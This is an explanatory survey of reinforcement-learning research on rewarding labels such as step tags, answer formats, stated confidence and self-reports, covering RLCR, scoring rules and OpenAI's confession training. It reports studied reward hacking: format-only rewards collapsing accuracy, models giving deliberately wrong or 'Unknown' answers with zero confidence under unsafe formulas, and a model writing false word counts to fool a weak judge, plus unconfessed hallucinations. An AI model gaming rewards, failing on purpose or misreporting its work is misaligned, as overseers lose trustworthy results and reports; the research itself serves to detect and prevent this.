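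The plain average raised the success rate on familiar ALFWorld tasks by 11.5 percentage points, even though it weighted the step scores three times as heavily as success. On new types of task, the gain was only 0.8 points. Cheng and colleagues conclude that this reward fitted the training tasks without transferring to others. A developer who tested only familiar tasks would have missed how narrow the improvement was.

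RLVMR did much better than the success-only reward on new types of task, but the tags may not explain most of its advantage. On ALFWorld, GiGPO, which doesn't reward tags, achieved about two-thirds of RLVMR's improvement over the success-only reward. On ScienceWorld, GiGPO did worse than the success-only reward, while RLVMR did much better. Neither comparison includes an agent that receives RLVMR's step rewards for the same actions without writing tags.

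The last row of the table comes from a search over reward formulas. A small language model, the proposer, writes formulas that combine the four numbers. Each formula serves as the reward for training an agent, and the proposer is rewarded according to how many held-back tasks that agent completes. A step score therefore stays in the formula only if rewarding it tends to produce agents that finish more tasks. A version that could change the formula during training reached 76.4% on new types of ALFWorld task. The search ties the label reward to what agents do, but it requires a training run for every candidate formula.

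### Format rewards and lost accuracy

Cheng and colleagues also rewarded mathematical answers for their form. One score depended on whether the model put its final answer in a box, and another on whether it used markers such as "Step 1". Like a planning tag, a "Step 1" marker makes the work look orderly but doesn't show that it is good.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, a collection of competition problems. With a reward for correct answers alone, accuracy on MATH was 59.1%. Adding a reward for boxed answers lowered it to 56.8%, and rewarding a plain average of four scores, including one for step markers, lowered it to 54.9%. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, accuracy rose slightly, from 82.9% with the correctness reward to 83.9% with the boxed-answer reward added and 83.6% with the average. They think the model traded reasoning for formatting. Some of the gain on GSM8K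 may come from the scoring program finding answers it had previously missed.

Another test used a reversed formatting score, which penalized correct formatting. The proposer learned to give this score a negative weight, so that correct formatting was rewarded again. It could learn this because its own reward depended on correct answers.

In a small experiment from 2026, a researcher used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems, with eight sampled outputs per problem. The prompt asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer between two markers. The researcher rewarded the model only for using the markers, whether or not the answer was correct. Over 100 training steps, the share of outputs in the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. After the first 20 steps, the format share was already 0.967 and accuracy had dropped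 to 0.060.

One possible explanation is that the markers come after the reasoning, so GRPO also rewards the reasoning that leads to them. The experiment capped outputs at 512 tokens, so the model could run out of room for the markers after a long calculation but not after an immediate guess. Training could therefore have favored guessing, although the scores alone cannot confirm this.

Combining the two rewards avoided the collapse. With a weight of 0.7 on correctness and 0.3 on format, the share of outputs in the right format rose from 0.390 to 0.838, and accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.325. In a run that rewarded only correctness, accuracy rose to 0.335, but the share in the right format fell to 0.062. Rewarding what a model does can therefore also make it less likely to produce a label that the reward does not score.

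These figures come from one run per reward, with a very small model and 50 evaluation problems. The accuracy measure compared the last number in each output with the correct answer, so it occasionally scored an output wrongly. Small differences between the runs are therefore unreliable, but occasional scoring errors can't explain a fall to about a tenth of the original accuracy. One run can't establish how often a format-only reward has this effect, or whether larger models would lose as much accuracy.

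### Phone agents that do what they intend

The phone agents that Hu and colleagues trained write a thought and then act, for example by tapping the screen or pressing the back button. Their reward combines the correctness of the action with its consistency with the thought:

reward = 0.85 × action score + 0.15 × (s + 1) / 2

Here s runs from −1 for a thought that contradicts the action to 1 for one that matches it, with a neutral score of 0 for vague thoughts.

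In many of the tests, the researchers covered or altered part of the screen, or changed the instruction, so that the original next step no longer made sense. The agent was supposed to go back or return to the home screen instead of guessing. The untrained model handled 13.88% of these tests correctly, and the fully trained agent handled 80.21%.

Very little of this improvement came from rewarding consistency. Supervised training on example responses had already raised the figure to 71.20%. The table isolates the effect of the consistency reward during reinforcement learning, both with standard GRPO and with a modified version that still provides a training signal when all attempts in a group earn the same reward.

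| Training | Traps handled correctly | Ordinary steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, action reward only | 76.81% | 66.14% |
| Standard GRPO, with consistency reward | 78.29% | 64.36% |
| Modified GRPO, action reward only | 78.58% | 66.35% |
| Modified GRPO, with consistency reward | 80.21% | 65.62% |

The test set had 677 traps and 954 ordinary steps. Under standard GRPO, adding the consistency reward led the agent to handle about 10 more traps correctly but about 17 fewer ordinary steps. Under the modified version, it handled about 11 more traps and about 7 fewer ordinary steps. Differences this small could easily change with another training run. Including trap examples in training mattered far more, since an agent trained without them handled only 16.84% of the traps.

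The easiest way to earn the consistency reward is to choose an action first and then announce it. "I will press back" matches pressing back even if that action is wrong or the sentence had no influence on the choice. A wrong action with a matching thought earns up to 0.15, but a correct action earns up to 0.85 even when it contradicts the thought, so the agent has little reason to give up correct actions for consistency.

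The model also still has an incentive to be vague. If a specific thought either fully matches the action or fully contradicts it, the model earns more reward by being vague when its specific thoughts would match its actions less than half of the time.

Hu and colleagues did check for a different shortcut, backing out of everything. They found that reinforcement learning made agents less likely to continue when they should have stopped, without making them stop more often when they should have continued. But their three main measures (the type of action, its details and whether both were correct) all concern the action, so they would not show whether thoughts had become vaguer or whether a different thought would have led to a different action.

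### Predictions about separate attempts

A model can't adjust its action to fit a label that it writes in a separate output. In *Meta-Awareness Enhances Reasoning Models*, Kim, Jang and Yang (2025) separated the two by giving a model two prompts for each math problem. One asked it to solve the problem, and the other asked it to predict what its solutions would be like. The model produced 16 solutions and 16 predictions per problem.

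The solutions earned a reward for correct answers. Each prediction had three parts, and its reward was the average of their scores:

- *Length* scores 1 if the predicted length falls between those of the shortest and longest correct solutions, and 0 otherwise.
- *Difficulty* scores 0.01^|d|, where d is the difference between the predicted and actual shares of correct solutions. A prediction that is off by 0.1 scores about 0.63, and one that is off by 0.5 scores 0.1.
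- *Concepts* scores the share of the listed mathematical concepts that appear in more correct solutions than incorrect ones.

In the basic method, the model writes its solutions without the predictions in its context, so they can't guide a solution as a plan might. The solutions also get no reward for making a prediction come true. Rewarding the predictions can therefore improve the solutions only through the weights that produce both. The experiment bears on whether this shared-weight effect helps or harms the model's behavior, which the theory left open.

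The prediction reward appears to help a little. For Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 54.2% with the prediction reward and 51.0% with ordinary GRPO. For the 14B version, it was 58.1% against 56.7%. Kim and colleagues report the smaller model's gain as 6.2%, a relative increase equal to about three percentage points. Accuracy also rose by about one point on logic and science benchmarks and by about half a point on coding, although training used only mathematics.

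With the predictions, the model also generated about a third more text per problem during training, since they averaged 36% of the length of the solutions. Kim and colleagues found that training for more steps with ordinary GRPO did not produce the same gain. This makes extra computation a less likely explanation, but it does not show that the predictions had to be accurate. A stronger control would score each prediction against the solutions to a different problem. If accuracy still rose, practice at writing predictions would be enough to raise it.

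A model could earn much of the prediction reward without being good at predicting its own solutions. When correct solutions vary from 800 to 5,000 tokens, any guess in between gets the full score for length. The concept score is the share of listed words that count as matches, so one likely word can earn as much as a careful list. If all 16 solutions are correct, a word needs to appear in only one of them, so a common word like "equation" might be enough.

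To prevent reward hacking, Kim and colleagues did not count concepts that already appeared in the problem, since a model could copy those, but a model could still use generic words as a shortcut. They also compared the model's predictions with its actual pass rates and solution lengths, and found that the match improved with training. This is better evidence than a rising reward alone, especially for pass rates, where a wide range of guesses can't earn full marks.

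A model would not benefit from failing deliberately either. If it failed every attempt and predicted those failures, it would get a full score for difficulty but zero for length and concepts, or a third of the maximum. *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models*, the version of the paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, also rewards both predictions and correct answers.

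### Credit for steps that make a difference

A rule that rewards looking in a new cabinet does so whether or not looking there was useful. *Learning to Explore* (2026) instead values exploration by its connection to later success. Its agents write "explore" and "memory" tags, and the value depends on how likely a given piece of exploration and memory is among attempts that succeed from the current state. The method also discounts the benefit of exploring by γ², because the agent needs one step to see something new and another to use it. If γ is 0.95, exploring has to be worth about 11% more than an immediate benefit to outweigh it.

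Looking only at successful attempts can mislead. By Bayes' rule, with e for the exploration and s for the current state,

p(e | s, success) = p(e | s) × p(success | e, s) / p(success | s)

This probability can be high because exploration makes success more likely, or because the agent explores in nearly every attempt. If "explore" appears in 90% of successes and 90% of failures, it has no connection with success. Even if the two rates really differ, the cause might be some other choice by the agent that leads to both exploration and success.

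*Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* makes this objection to most existing step rewards, which favor steps that look like retrieval, reflection or verification without estimating whether they contribute to success. It proposes CVT-RL, a training method that estimates a step's contribution by intervening on it, for example by deleting it. In its simplest form, this kind of credit is

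credit = P(success with the step) − P(success with the step deleted or replaced)

Suppose the household agent finishes 70% of tasks after writing a plan. If it also finishes 70% when the plan is removed, the plan earns no reward, however sensible it looks. An "explore" tag also earns no reward if it correctly describes the next command but doesn't affect it.

An intervention has to leave the agent able to continue reasonably. If the agent has picked up a mug and the edited text no longer mentions it, the agent may fail because the text doesn't match what has happened, and the deleted step would seem more important than it was. CVT-RL checks whether its interventions are valid.

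Estimating this credit precisely also takes many continuations. If the success rate is near 50% and the agent continues eight times with the step and eight times without it, the estimated difference has a standard error of 25 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes about 200 continuations of each kind. Training can average out some of the noise over many tasks, but it would still be hard to identify which individual plan helped.

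Useful steps can also get almost no credit when they overlap. If the agent notes twice that the mug is in cabinet 3, deleting either note changes little because the other remains, although deleting both might cause the agent to fail. An agent could earn more reward by keeping each vital fact in a single rewarded step, which would make it less robust to a mistake in that step.

Credit of this kind measures how much the agent depends on a step, not how well the agent performs. Suppose one agent finishes 80% of tasks with its planning tag and 78% without it, while another finishes 60% with the tag and none without it. The tag's credit is 0.02 for the better agent and 0.60 for the worse one. If training adds this credit to the reward for success, the worse agent gets the higher total reward once the credit has a weight above about 0.34. Training may not make an agent more dependent on the tag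 if it treats the estimated credit as a fixed number and never updates the model on the edited attempts. Even so, a developer who saw only the rising credit could mistake growing dependence on the tag for better planning. The success rate without the tag would distinguish the two agents.

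## Training experiments that reward stated confidence

A stated confidence is easier to check than a plan or a step tag, because a program only has to compare the number with whether the answer was right. Because the model states its confidence after answering, the reward can also change which answers training favors, as it can with any label added afterward. Depending on the formula, the reward can favor the best answer the model can give or a deliberately wrong answer with low stated confidence.

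### Proper scoring rules

A *scoring rule* turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. Suppose a model states confidence q in its answer, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared error (q − y)². The *log score* is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, so a training reward subtracts them.

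A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the (q − p)² term depends on the stated confidence q, and it is smallest when q equals p, the chance that the answer is right. If that chance is 60%, the average Brier penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.33 for stating 0.9. The log score is also proper, but its penalty for confident mistakes is much larger. For a wrong answer stated with a confidence of 0.99, the penalty is 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log score. At a confidence of 1, the log penalty for a wrong answer is infinite.

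Once a model has given its answer, a proper scoring rule gives it the best average score for stating its confidence honestly, but the rule does not reward it for answering correctly. If the model honestly states its probability p of being right, its Brier penalty averages p(1 − p), which is zero when p is either 0 or 1. A model rewarded only on the Brier term therefore does as well with an answer that is sure to be wrong as with one that is sure to be right, and it loses 0.25 on average by attempting a question it has an even chance of getting right.

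### When a deliberately wrong answer pays more

The RLCR method of Damani and colleagues adds a reward for correctness:

reward = y − (q − y)²

If the model honestly states its chance of being correct, p, its reward averages p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so an answer that is more likely to be correct earns more on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, which is less than the average reward for an honest attempt with any chance of success.

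Replacing the Brier score with the log score removes this guarantee. The average reward for an honest attempt is then

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

When the model has a 50% chance of being right (p = 0.5), an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.19. The model does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero, which earns a reward of 0. An honest attempt earns more than that only when p exceeds about 0.65. When p is below about 0.27, improving the answer lowers the expected reward. For example, raising p from 0.05 to 0.20 lowers it from −0.15 to −0.30.

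The Brier score causes the same problem if its weight is too large. With a weight of 2, the average reward for honest confidence is p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. The table shows this average for each formula.

| Reward | p = 0 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus Brier score | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 0 | −0.13 | 0 | 0.38 | 1 |
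| Correctness minus log score | 0 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Minus Brier score alone | 0 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.19 | 0 |

Damani and colleagues proved a general condition for avoiding the problem. At every confidence level, the bonus for a correct answer must be at least as large as the extra penalty the scoring rule gives a right answer over a wrong one. This extra penalty is greatest at a confidence of zero, where a right answer is furthest from the stated confidence. Under the Brier score, this maximum is 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. Under the log score, the extra penalty has no upper limit, so no finite bonus is enough unless the developer sets a minimum stated confidence above zero.

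### RLCR

Damani and colleagues tested their formula on Qwen2.5-7B, using a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. Most of their experiments used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs mixed with irrelevant ones. They trained on 20,000 questions and removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of them, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence from 0 to 1, each in its own tags.

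One comparison model earned a reward only for correct answers and had to state its confidence when tested. Another comparison used that model's answers but took the confidence from a separate classifier of the same size, trained to predict which answers were right. To calculate the *calibration error*, the researchers sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, giving larger groups more weight.

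| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other test sets | Calibration error on those sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Compared with the correctness reward alone, RLCR cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.21 on the other sets, with little change in accuracy. An error of 0.21 is still large. Ordinary training had worsened calibration on unfamiliar questions, and RLCR reversed that.

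RLCR also made the confidence scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, the AUROC was 0.69 with RLCR and 0.50 with the correctness reward alone, which is no better than chance. In a similar experiment on mathematics, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 while accuracy stayed at about 73%. On this task, the separate classifier was as well calibrated as RLCR and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR.

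RLCR changes the reward and also prompts the model to analyze uncertainty. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. When they asked the correctness-only model to write the analysis, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's stated confidences were consistent with one another. If a question has only one right answer, the confidences a model gives to different answers should add up to no more than 1. On HotpotQA, the totals clustered around 1. On other questions they often exceeded 1, though by less than the correctness-only model's totals did.

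In the experiments, a program that sampled several answers to a question and weighted each one's vote by the model's stated confidence chose the right answer more often than a simple majority vote did. The experiments did not measure whether the model itself is more likely to decline, check its work or ask for help when it states a low confidence. In the RiskEval experiments, other models kept answering whatever the penalty for mistakes, so more accurate confidence might not change whether a model answers.

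### "Unknown", with a confidence of zero

Damani and colleagues also tried unsafe reward formulas, but did not find clear evidence of deliberate failure on realistic questions. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found such evidence in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They trained three small models with a range of formulas, some of which they had proved safe. In one version of HotpotQA, they removed two sources at random from each question, which made the question harder if those sources were relevant. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B. The "small log score" has a weight of about 0.19, low enough to be safe for every confidence the model could state.

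| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard | Overall calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 0.551 |
| Correctness minus small log score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 0.104 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 0.064 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.041 |
| Correctness minus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.024 |
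| Minus Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.005 |

A developer who chose among these models by calibration error alone would pick the one that almost never answers correctly. AUROC would be misleading too. It rose from 0.75 with the standard Brier formula to 0.89 with the doubled Brier score and 0.97 with the full log score, because a serious attempt is easy to tell from a deliberate failure. The labels became more accurate as the answers became worse, which is a severe form of decoupling.

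The doubled Brier score reduced accuracy most on hard questions, as the theory predicts. Accuracy was 16% lower than with the correctness reward on easy questions, 45% lower on medium ones and 54% lower on hard ones. Tan and colleagues warn that this selective failure can be hard to notice, because overall accuracy may still rise during training as the model improves on other questions.

The researchers looked at responses from the last training step with this reward. For one question, the model named the same company in all eight attempts, with a confidence of 60 or 70 out of 100. For another, it answered "Hog" twice with similar confidence, but in the other six attempts it wrote "Unknown" or an equivalent with a confidence of zero. For a third question, it declined to answer all eight times. The researchers picked these examples by hand to illustrate the pattern.

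The scoring program counted "unknown" as wrong, although it may be a useful answer when the evidence is missing. The fall in accuracy therefore includes both sensible refusals and abandoned attempts that might have succeeded. The change is a loss for a user who wants a best guess with an honest confidence level, but some of it may be an improvement for a user who would rather have no answer than a doubtful one.

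The unsafe formulas did not always cause this behavior. On the original HotpotQA questions, Qwen2.5-3B lost only about one percentage point of accuracy with either the doubled Brier score or the full log score. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both formulas drove Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy almost to zero, but Qwen3-4B remained accurate. Even when the theory shows that failing would earn more reward, models do not always learn to fail during training.

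A safe formula can also lower accuracy. One that combined features of the Brier and log scores reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on easier problems in the mathematics set from 53.1% to 33.1%. Tan and colleagues suggest that heavy penalties for high confidence favored the model's less confident responses, which were correct less often and left it fewer good solutions to learn from. The proof covers only the best possible policy and doesn't describe what happens during training.

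Even the standard Brier formula sometimes changed how often a model tried to answer. On the hard questions with missing sources, Qwen3-4B declined about 27% of the time before training, about 25% after training with the Brier formula, and 6% after training with the correctness reward. The correctness reward therefore suppressed refusals, while the Brier formula mostly left them in place. One possible reason is that the average reward for a guess under the Brier formula is p², where p is the chance of being right, and this is a weak incentive when p is small. A guess with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.10 under the correctness reward but only 0.01 under the Brier formula, so training with the Brier formula would still encourage guessing, but much less.

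Tan and colleagues also saw a failure unrelated to unsafe rewards. In several runs, Qwen2.5-3B gave a confidence of about 10 out of 100 for hundreds of training steps while its accuracy kept improving. In one response, it said its answer came directly from a source, then gave a confidence of 10. The researchers think it mistook the scale for one from 0 to 10. The problem mostly disappeared when they repeated the runs, but it shows that a model's statement about its source and its stated confidence can contradict each other in the same response, even under a sound reward.

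### Training the number but not the answer

Another way to protect accuracy is to keep the confidence reward from influencing the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the log score without any reward for correctness. This formula would favor deliberately wrong answers if it could influence them. The model therefore wrote its answer first, and the training program treated that answer as part of the question, updating the model only on the confidence that followed.

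Researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on trivia questions and had it state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. They limited how close the corresponding probability could get to 0 or 1, so a single mistake could not bring an infinite penalty. The model's calibration improved substantially, including on types of questions outside the training set.

Fixing the answer this way removes the model's direct incentive to fail on purpose, but training its stated confidence can still change later answers because both depend on the same weights.

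### From confidence to answering or abstaining

A user who needs reliable answers may want the model to abstain when it is unsure. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed training for *behavioral calibration*, which means that the model answers if its chance of being right is at least some threshold t, and otherwise abstains. The less a user can tolerate mistakes, the higher they set t.

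They first tried to directly train the model's decision about whether to answer. Each prompt stated a randomly chosen threshold t and the RiskEval scoring rule, which penalizes a wrong answer by t/(1 − t). Under this rule, answering is worthwhile only if the model's chance of being right is at least t.

In preliminary experiments on mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct did not learn to adjust to the threshold in the prompt and abstained about equally often at every value. It declined too many questions at a threshold of zero, where a wrong guess carries no penalty, and still gave wrong answers at a threshold of 1. Wu and colleagues think that the random thresholds made the training signal too noisy. The runs they show lasted only 60 steps, so longer training or a different setup might do better.

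In their next method, the model always gives an answer and a confidence q, and a program shows the user the answer if q is at least a threshold t and abstains otherwise. Wu and colleagues derived the training reward by averaging over all possible thresholds. To keep the rewards within limits, they gave a correct answer 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its average reward is 2p − 1, so answering is still at least as good as abstaining exactly when p is at least t.

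If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the program answers for a share q of them, which contributes q(2y − 1) to the average. It abstains for the rest, which contributes q − q². The total is

q(2y − 1) + q − q² = 2qy − q² = y − (q − y)²

This is exactly the RLCR reward. Stating a confidence of 0.7 means accepting the bet at every threshold up to 0.7 and refusing it at every higher one. Giving more weight to very low and very high thresholds produces a version of the log score, with limits on extreme confidence.

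On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, the model answered 39.5% correctly when it had to answer every problem, compared with 36.1% for a model trained only on correctness. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the program made the right decision (showing a correct answer or withholding a wrong one) on 78.2% of problems, compared with 38.8% when it used the correctness-only model's confidence. Always abstaining would have been right on 60.5%, so the trained confidence scores helped the program distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

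On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the result was less useful. The model had trained only on mathematics and got 5.8% of these questions right, so always abstaining would have been the right decision 94.2% of the time. The program made the right decision 14.2% of the time before training and 54.0% after it, which suggests that some of the calibration carried over.

In the first experiment, the model decided whether to abstain, and training changed how often it did so but did not make it respond to the threshold. In the second, the program made the decision, so abstention followed the threshold automatically. The second experiment shows that the label became a better input for a decision, but not that the model learned to make that decision.

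Wu and colleagues also trained the model to give a confidence for each step of its solution, although the reward depended only on the final answer. Multiplying the step confidences to get an overall confidence can hide errors in them. If a wrong solution has ten steps and the model gives each a confidence of 0.8, the overall confidence is suitably low, at 0.11, even though no step is marked as doubtful. If the overall confidence is instead the lowest step confidence, the model has to mark at least one step as doubtful to give the whole solution a low confidence. This produced better step confidences, as measured by a judge model.

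### Why the numbers stay in a narrow range

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that a model writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per mathematics question from three models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5, and most wrong answers also had high confidence. The researchers call this starting distribution the *confidence prior*.

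They proved that the push toward a confidence value is proportional to how often the model already uses it. Suppose an answer has a 20% chance of being right, but the model states 0.9 in 99% of its responses and 0.2 in the other 1%. Stating 0.2 would earn a much better Brier score, yet the push toward it is about 25 times weaker than if the model used the two numbers equally often. A group of eight responses has a 92% chance of not including 0.2 at all, and the group then gives no direct evidence that 0.2 would have scored better.

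When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell, but its stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better than before. The model mostly switched between a few familiar confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. A model can have a low calibration error without recognizing its mistakes. For example, a model that gets 70% of answers right and always states a confidence of 0.7 has a calibration error of zero.

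The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to state a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning begins. For each question, the method samples 50 responses and gives each a target confidence halfway between the share of responses that were right and that response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 40% were right, the target is 0.7 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for each target value. It learns to state low confidence after wrong answers, but learns reasoning only from correct ones. Across 16 test sets, five confidence training methods produced better-calibrated models when they started from this one, with about the same accuracy.

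Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found a similarly narrow range of written confidence scores in models trained on mathematics and programming. A program that filters answers by confidence can set its cutoff only between values that the model uses. After training, the written scores allowed 10 to 22 different cutoffs, even when the reward included calibration.

Their comparison was less favorable to RLCR than the original experiments. They also used Qwen3-8B and averaged the results over three runs:

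| Measure | Correctness reward only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| Mathematics, calibration error | 0.199 | 0.159 |
| Programming, accuracy | 58.1% | 55.3% |
| Programming, calibration error | 0.182 | 0.075 |

Among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, RLCR got 91.0% right in mathematics and 60.8% in programming, compared with 91.5% and 65.2% for the correctness-only model. Better calibration did not make the selected answers more accurate, partly because RLCR had fewer right answers overall. The differences are small enough that other runs might change them, but RLCR's guarantee about the best policy did not ensure equal accuracy in practice.

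Contrary to Wang and colleagues, Fan and colleagues found that RLCR's confidence separated right from wrong answers much better than the untrained model's, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.64. Both groups used the same model and mathematics training set but different prompts and tests, so the starting distribution may limit this kind of training without always preventing improvement.

A model's output probabilities can contain more information than the confidence score it writes. Fan and colleagues averaged the scores a model might have written, weighting each by its probability. For the correctness-only model in mathematics, this raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86, slightly above that of RLCR's written scores. The calibration error barely changed, so the averages were better for ranking answers than for estimating how often the answers were right.

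Their method, CREDO, trains a confidence measure that doesn't depend on a written number. It reserves two tokens, H and L, and after each answer calculates

confidence = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))

If the model gives H a probability of 0.03 and L a probability of 0.01, the confidence is 0.75. Because this value can change smoothly, training can adjust it directly toward the target instead of waiting for the model to sample a better number. CREDO allowed 372 cutoffs in mathematics and 932 in programming. Among the most confident 80% of its mathematics answers, 96.2% were right.

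CREDO also uses confidence to improve the answers. In training, it gives more weight to answers with a larger gap between confidence and outcome, so confident mistakes and unexpected successes count more. In one run, removing this weighting lowered mathematics accuracy from 75.3% to 72.1%. This result does not show that the model consults its confidence when it answers, and a later step could not read the CREDO value unless a program put it into the text.

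## Training models to report their own failures

A stated confidence gives the chance that an answer is wrong, but not what is wrong with it. In December 2025, OpenAI introduced a method that uses *confessions*, which are reports on the answer as a whole. It trained a version of its reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking to write them. The training aims to make the reports accurate, not to change how the model behaves, so it can succeed completely even if the model misbehaves as often as before.

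### From the answer to the report

The model first answers a request and receives the usual reward for qualities such as correctness, style, helpfulness and safety. In some training attempts, it then receives a system message (an instruction from the developer, not the user) to report on that answer. In the report, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that applied, analyzes whether its answer satisfied each one, and describes any ambiguities or difficult judgment calls.

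A separate judge model reads the request, the answer and the report. It scores the report on whether the list is complete, the analysis is accurate and all the uncertainties are included. Training applies this score only to the report, and nothing in the report can change the answer's reward.

To see why the separation matters, suppose the household agent puts a dirty mug on the countertop and a faulty scoring program gives it the reward of 1 meant for a clean mug. If an honest report earned 1 but canceled the reward for the mug, admitting the mistake would earn 1 in total. Denying it would earn 1, or 2 if the judge believed the denial. Under OpenAI's rule, the agent keeps the reward for the mug either way, so admitting the mistake earns 2, while denying it earns 2 only if the judge believes the denial.

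The judge works without an answer key showing whether the model complied, so developers can add confessions to any training task instead of building special tasks that tempt the model to misbehave. For this reason, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, hope to increase confession training in step with the rest of reinforcement learning. But without an answer key, training rewards reports that the judge accepts, even if they are false.

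### A judge that couldn't count

OpenAI tested this risk by deliberately using a weak judge for both the answers and the reports. The tasks set a length for each sentence, such as writing a letter from a chef in sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to exploit this by writing the required number after each sentence, whatever its real length. In OpenAI's translated example, a sentence marked "(12)" has 20 words.

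During training, the judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the length rule. The model's reports improved even though the same weak judge scored them, and by the end the model reported nearly all of its failures. In its report on the chef's letter, it marked the length requirement as failed and wrote that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

Barak and colleagues found that the reports were also highly accurate when the answer had met the length rule, so the model did not reach nearly 100% by confessing to failure every time.

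The experiment did not include a model with the same training on answers but no reward for its reports, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the confession reward. Such a model might also have reported its failures more accurately over time, since a false number in brackets is easy to notice. The researchers expected its accuracy to stay flat, while a critic expected it to rise, based on unpublished coding experiments in which learning to cheat had not made models more likely to hide the cheating.

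### Results on unfamiliar tests

OpenAI also tested the model on tasks that differed from its training and tended to provoke misconduct. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the research, describes 12 evaluations, covering instruction following, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety rules), factual accuracy and an impossible coding task. In 11 of them, the model confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved.

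Five of the evaluations were about hallucinations, or invented facts. The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%. In 42.2% it neither hallucinated nor confessed, and in 11% it confessed to a hallucination that had not happened. These shares add up to only 95.3%, so calculations from them are approximate. They imply that the model admitted about 93% of its hallucinations, but that it also falsely confessed in about 21% of the cases without one, and that more than a fifth of its confessions were false.

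OpenAI's headline figure is that the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases, averaged across the evaluations. The percentage is out of all attempts, including those where the model had nothing to confess. A model could therefore get the same 4.4% by misbehaving half the time and failing to confess 9% of its misconduct, or by misbehaving 5% of the time and failing to confess 88% of it.

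For a later, somewhat improved training run, Barak and colleagues had another judge sort the reports into five categories. The table illustrates the categories with invented examples from the word-count task.

| What the report does | Example |
|---|---|
| Names a requirement that failed because of the misconduct | "The sentences have the wrong lengths, so I did not meet the length rule." |
| Mentions the misconduct without marking a requirement as failed | "Some of my counts are wrong", listed only under uncertainties |
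| Discusses the misconduct but is unsure whether it happened | "I can't tell whether the lengths are right." |
| Doesn't mention it | A report on the letter's topic and tone only |
| Denies it | "Every sentence has the required length." |

A correct report falls in the top row if the model misbehaved and in either of the bottom two rows if it didn't. Reports on answers without misconduct were mostly correct before training and changed little. When there was misconduct, the trained model was more likely to name a failed requirement and less likely to say it was unsure.

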